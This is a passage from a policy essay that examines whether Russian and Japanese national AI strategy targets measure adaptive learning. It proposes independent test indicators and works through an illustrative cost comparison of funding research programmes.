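The new targets are easier to check because they have figures and baselines. Between 2022 and 2030, yearly sales of AI services are meant to rise from 12 billion to at least 60 billion rubles, the number of AI graduates from 3,000 to 15,500 a year, and public trust in AI from 55% to at least 80%. The trust target has the same weakness as Japan's comfort target. People may trust a narrow system because it always does the same thing.

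Russian policy has since focused even more on the use of AI. According to HSE, the government planned to calculate the strategy's indicators from a survey of AI adoption by organisations. The Russian computer science centre FRC CSC (2026) reported that in April 2026 Putin ordered a national plan to have AI in use everywhere by 2030. The plan could succeed fully even if none of the systems learned after installation.

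Japan's comfort target measures whether people accept robots. Acceptance matters, because a home robot that frightens its owner is useless, but it isn't evidence of learning. The Cabinet Office also limits the target to "certain conditions" without specifying whom to ask, and people who have lived with a robot for a month may answer differently from people who have watched a film of it.

The target for scientific discovery comes closer, since a discovery requires a system to deal with something nobody has worked out before. By 2030, the system need only support the process of discovery for specific problems, but by 2050 a robot system must discover important principles by "thinking and acting" in natural science. A system with frozen weights could meet even the 2050 target, so success would be evidence of scientific ability but not necessarily of adaptive learning.

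Kuniyoshi's complaint that humanoid robots need retraining for every new task is the best guide to how far Japan still had to go in late 2025. He was describing robots in general, so his remarks do not show whether the funded projects were on course to meet their first targets, set for 2030.

### Three indicators that could prove the claim wrong

A government that wanted to test the claim could add three indicators. The numbers are only examples.

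1. **Gain from learning.** An independent body chooses hidden tasks after the developers have handed over their system. The system attempts them alongside a frozen control, and the indicator is the difference between their scores. The target might be ten percentage points.
2. **Growth in range.** Testers count how many of 20 unfamiliar kinds of task the system can master with a fixed amount of practice and no help from engineers. They repeat the count with 20 new kinds after a year of use, and give the new set to a fresh copy as well, in case it is easier. If the experienced system masters nine and the fresh copy four, a year of learning has made the system more general. If both master four, it hasn't.
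3. **Abilities kept.** Testers repeat the original tasks after the year and report the share that the system can still do. Like backward transfer, this figure means little by itself.

Japan could test the robots in ten homes that their developers have never visited. Russia's research centres could enter their best systems in one yearly test. Running such a test need not be expensive. ARC Prize's run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, a tiny fraction of the roughly $3.3 billion in Russia's road map. Writing good tests costs more than running them, and the testers would need new tasks each year.

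Early research may not have produced a system to test yet. A ministry could then say so, which would be more useful than presenting a count of papers as progress toward AGI.

### When "it is only a strategy" is a good answer

Defenders of national strategies can reply that a strategy sets a direction and doesn't have to prove its claims as a scientific paper does. A government has to choose which research to fund before it knows the results. If it could fund only what scientists had already shown to work, it would have little reason to fund basic research.

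This defence holds when the text states an aim, allows for failure and supports several approaches. It applies to most of what Russia wrote about AGI in 2019, since paragraph 30 sets a goal without claiming progress and includes other research alongside adaptive learning. It also partly applies to paragraph 33, which is meant to measure only whether research funding produced any research. Counting papers is a reasonable way to do that.

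The defence fails once someone uses the strategy as evidence. A minister who says that adaptive algorithms have brought the country closer to AGI is making a factual claim that the growing number of papers does not support.

### The cost of error in both directions

A government that accepts a false claim can spend years funding ordinary work that laboratories have renamed to match it. Rejecting a true claim may mean missing a real advance, and the Ministry of Economic Development warned that Russia could miss a technological breakthrough. Which mistake is worse depends on how valuable the advance would be.

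The invented figures for the laundry test make the comparison concrete. Suppose 1,000 research programmes each claim to have found a method that will keep broadening. As before, 200 are right, and the test passes 100 of them and 40 of the others. If each programme costs 3 billion euros and a successful one is worth 10 billion:

- Funding all of them costs 3,000 billion and returns 2,000 billion, a loss of 1,000 billion.
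- Funding none costs nothing but misses all 200 advances.
- Funding the 140 that pass costs 420 billion and returns 1,000 billion, a gain of 580 billion. It still wastes money on 40 programmes and misses 100 advances.

The result changes if success is worth much more. Of the 860 programmes that fail the test, 100 would succeed if funded. Funding all 860 costs 2,580 billion, which is worthwhile only if each success is worth more than about 26 billion. A government that believes, like Belikova, that the first country to develop strong AI will gain undeniable advantages could therefore decide to fund programmes even after they fail the test.

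If the prize is large enough, that reasoning would justify funding almost anything with some chance of success, including larger models, better memory systems and simulations of ant hills. It therefore gives a ministry no reason to prefer adaptive algorithms. To choose between these approaches, the ministry would need evidence about which is more likely to work.
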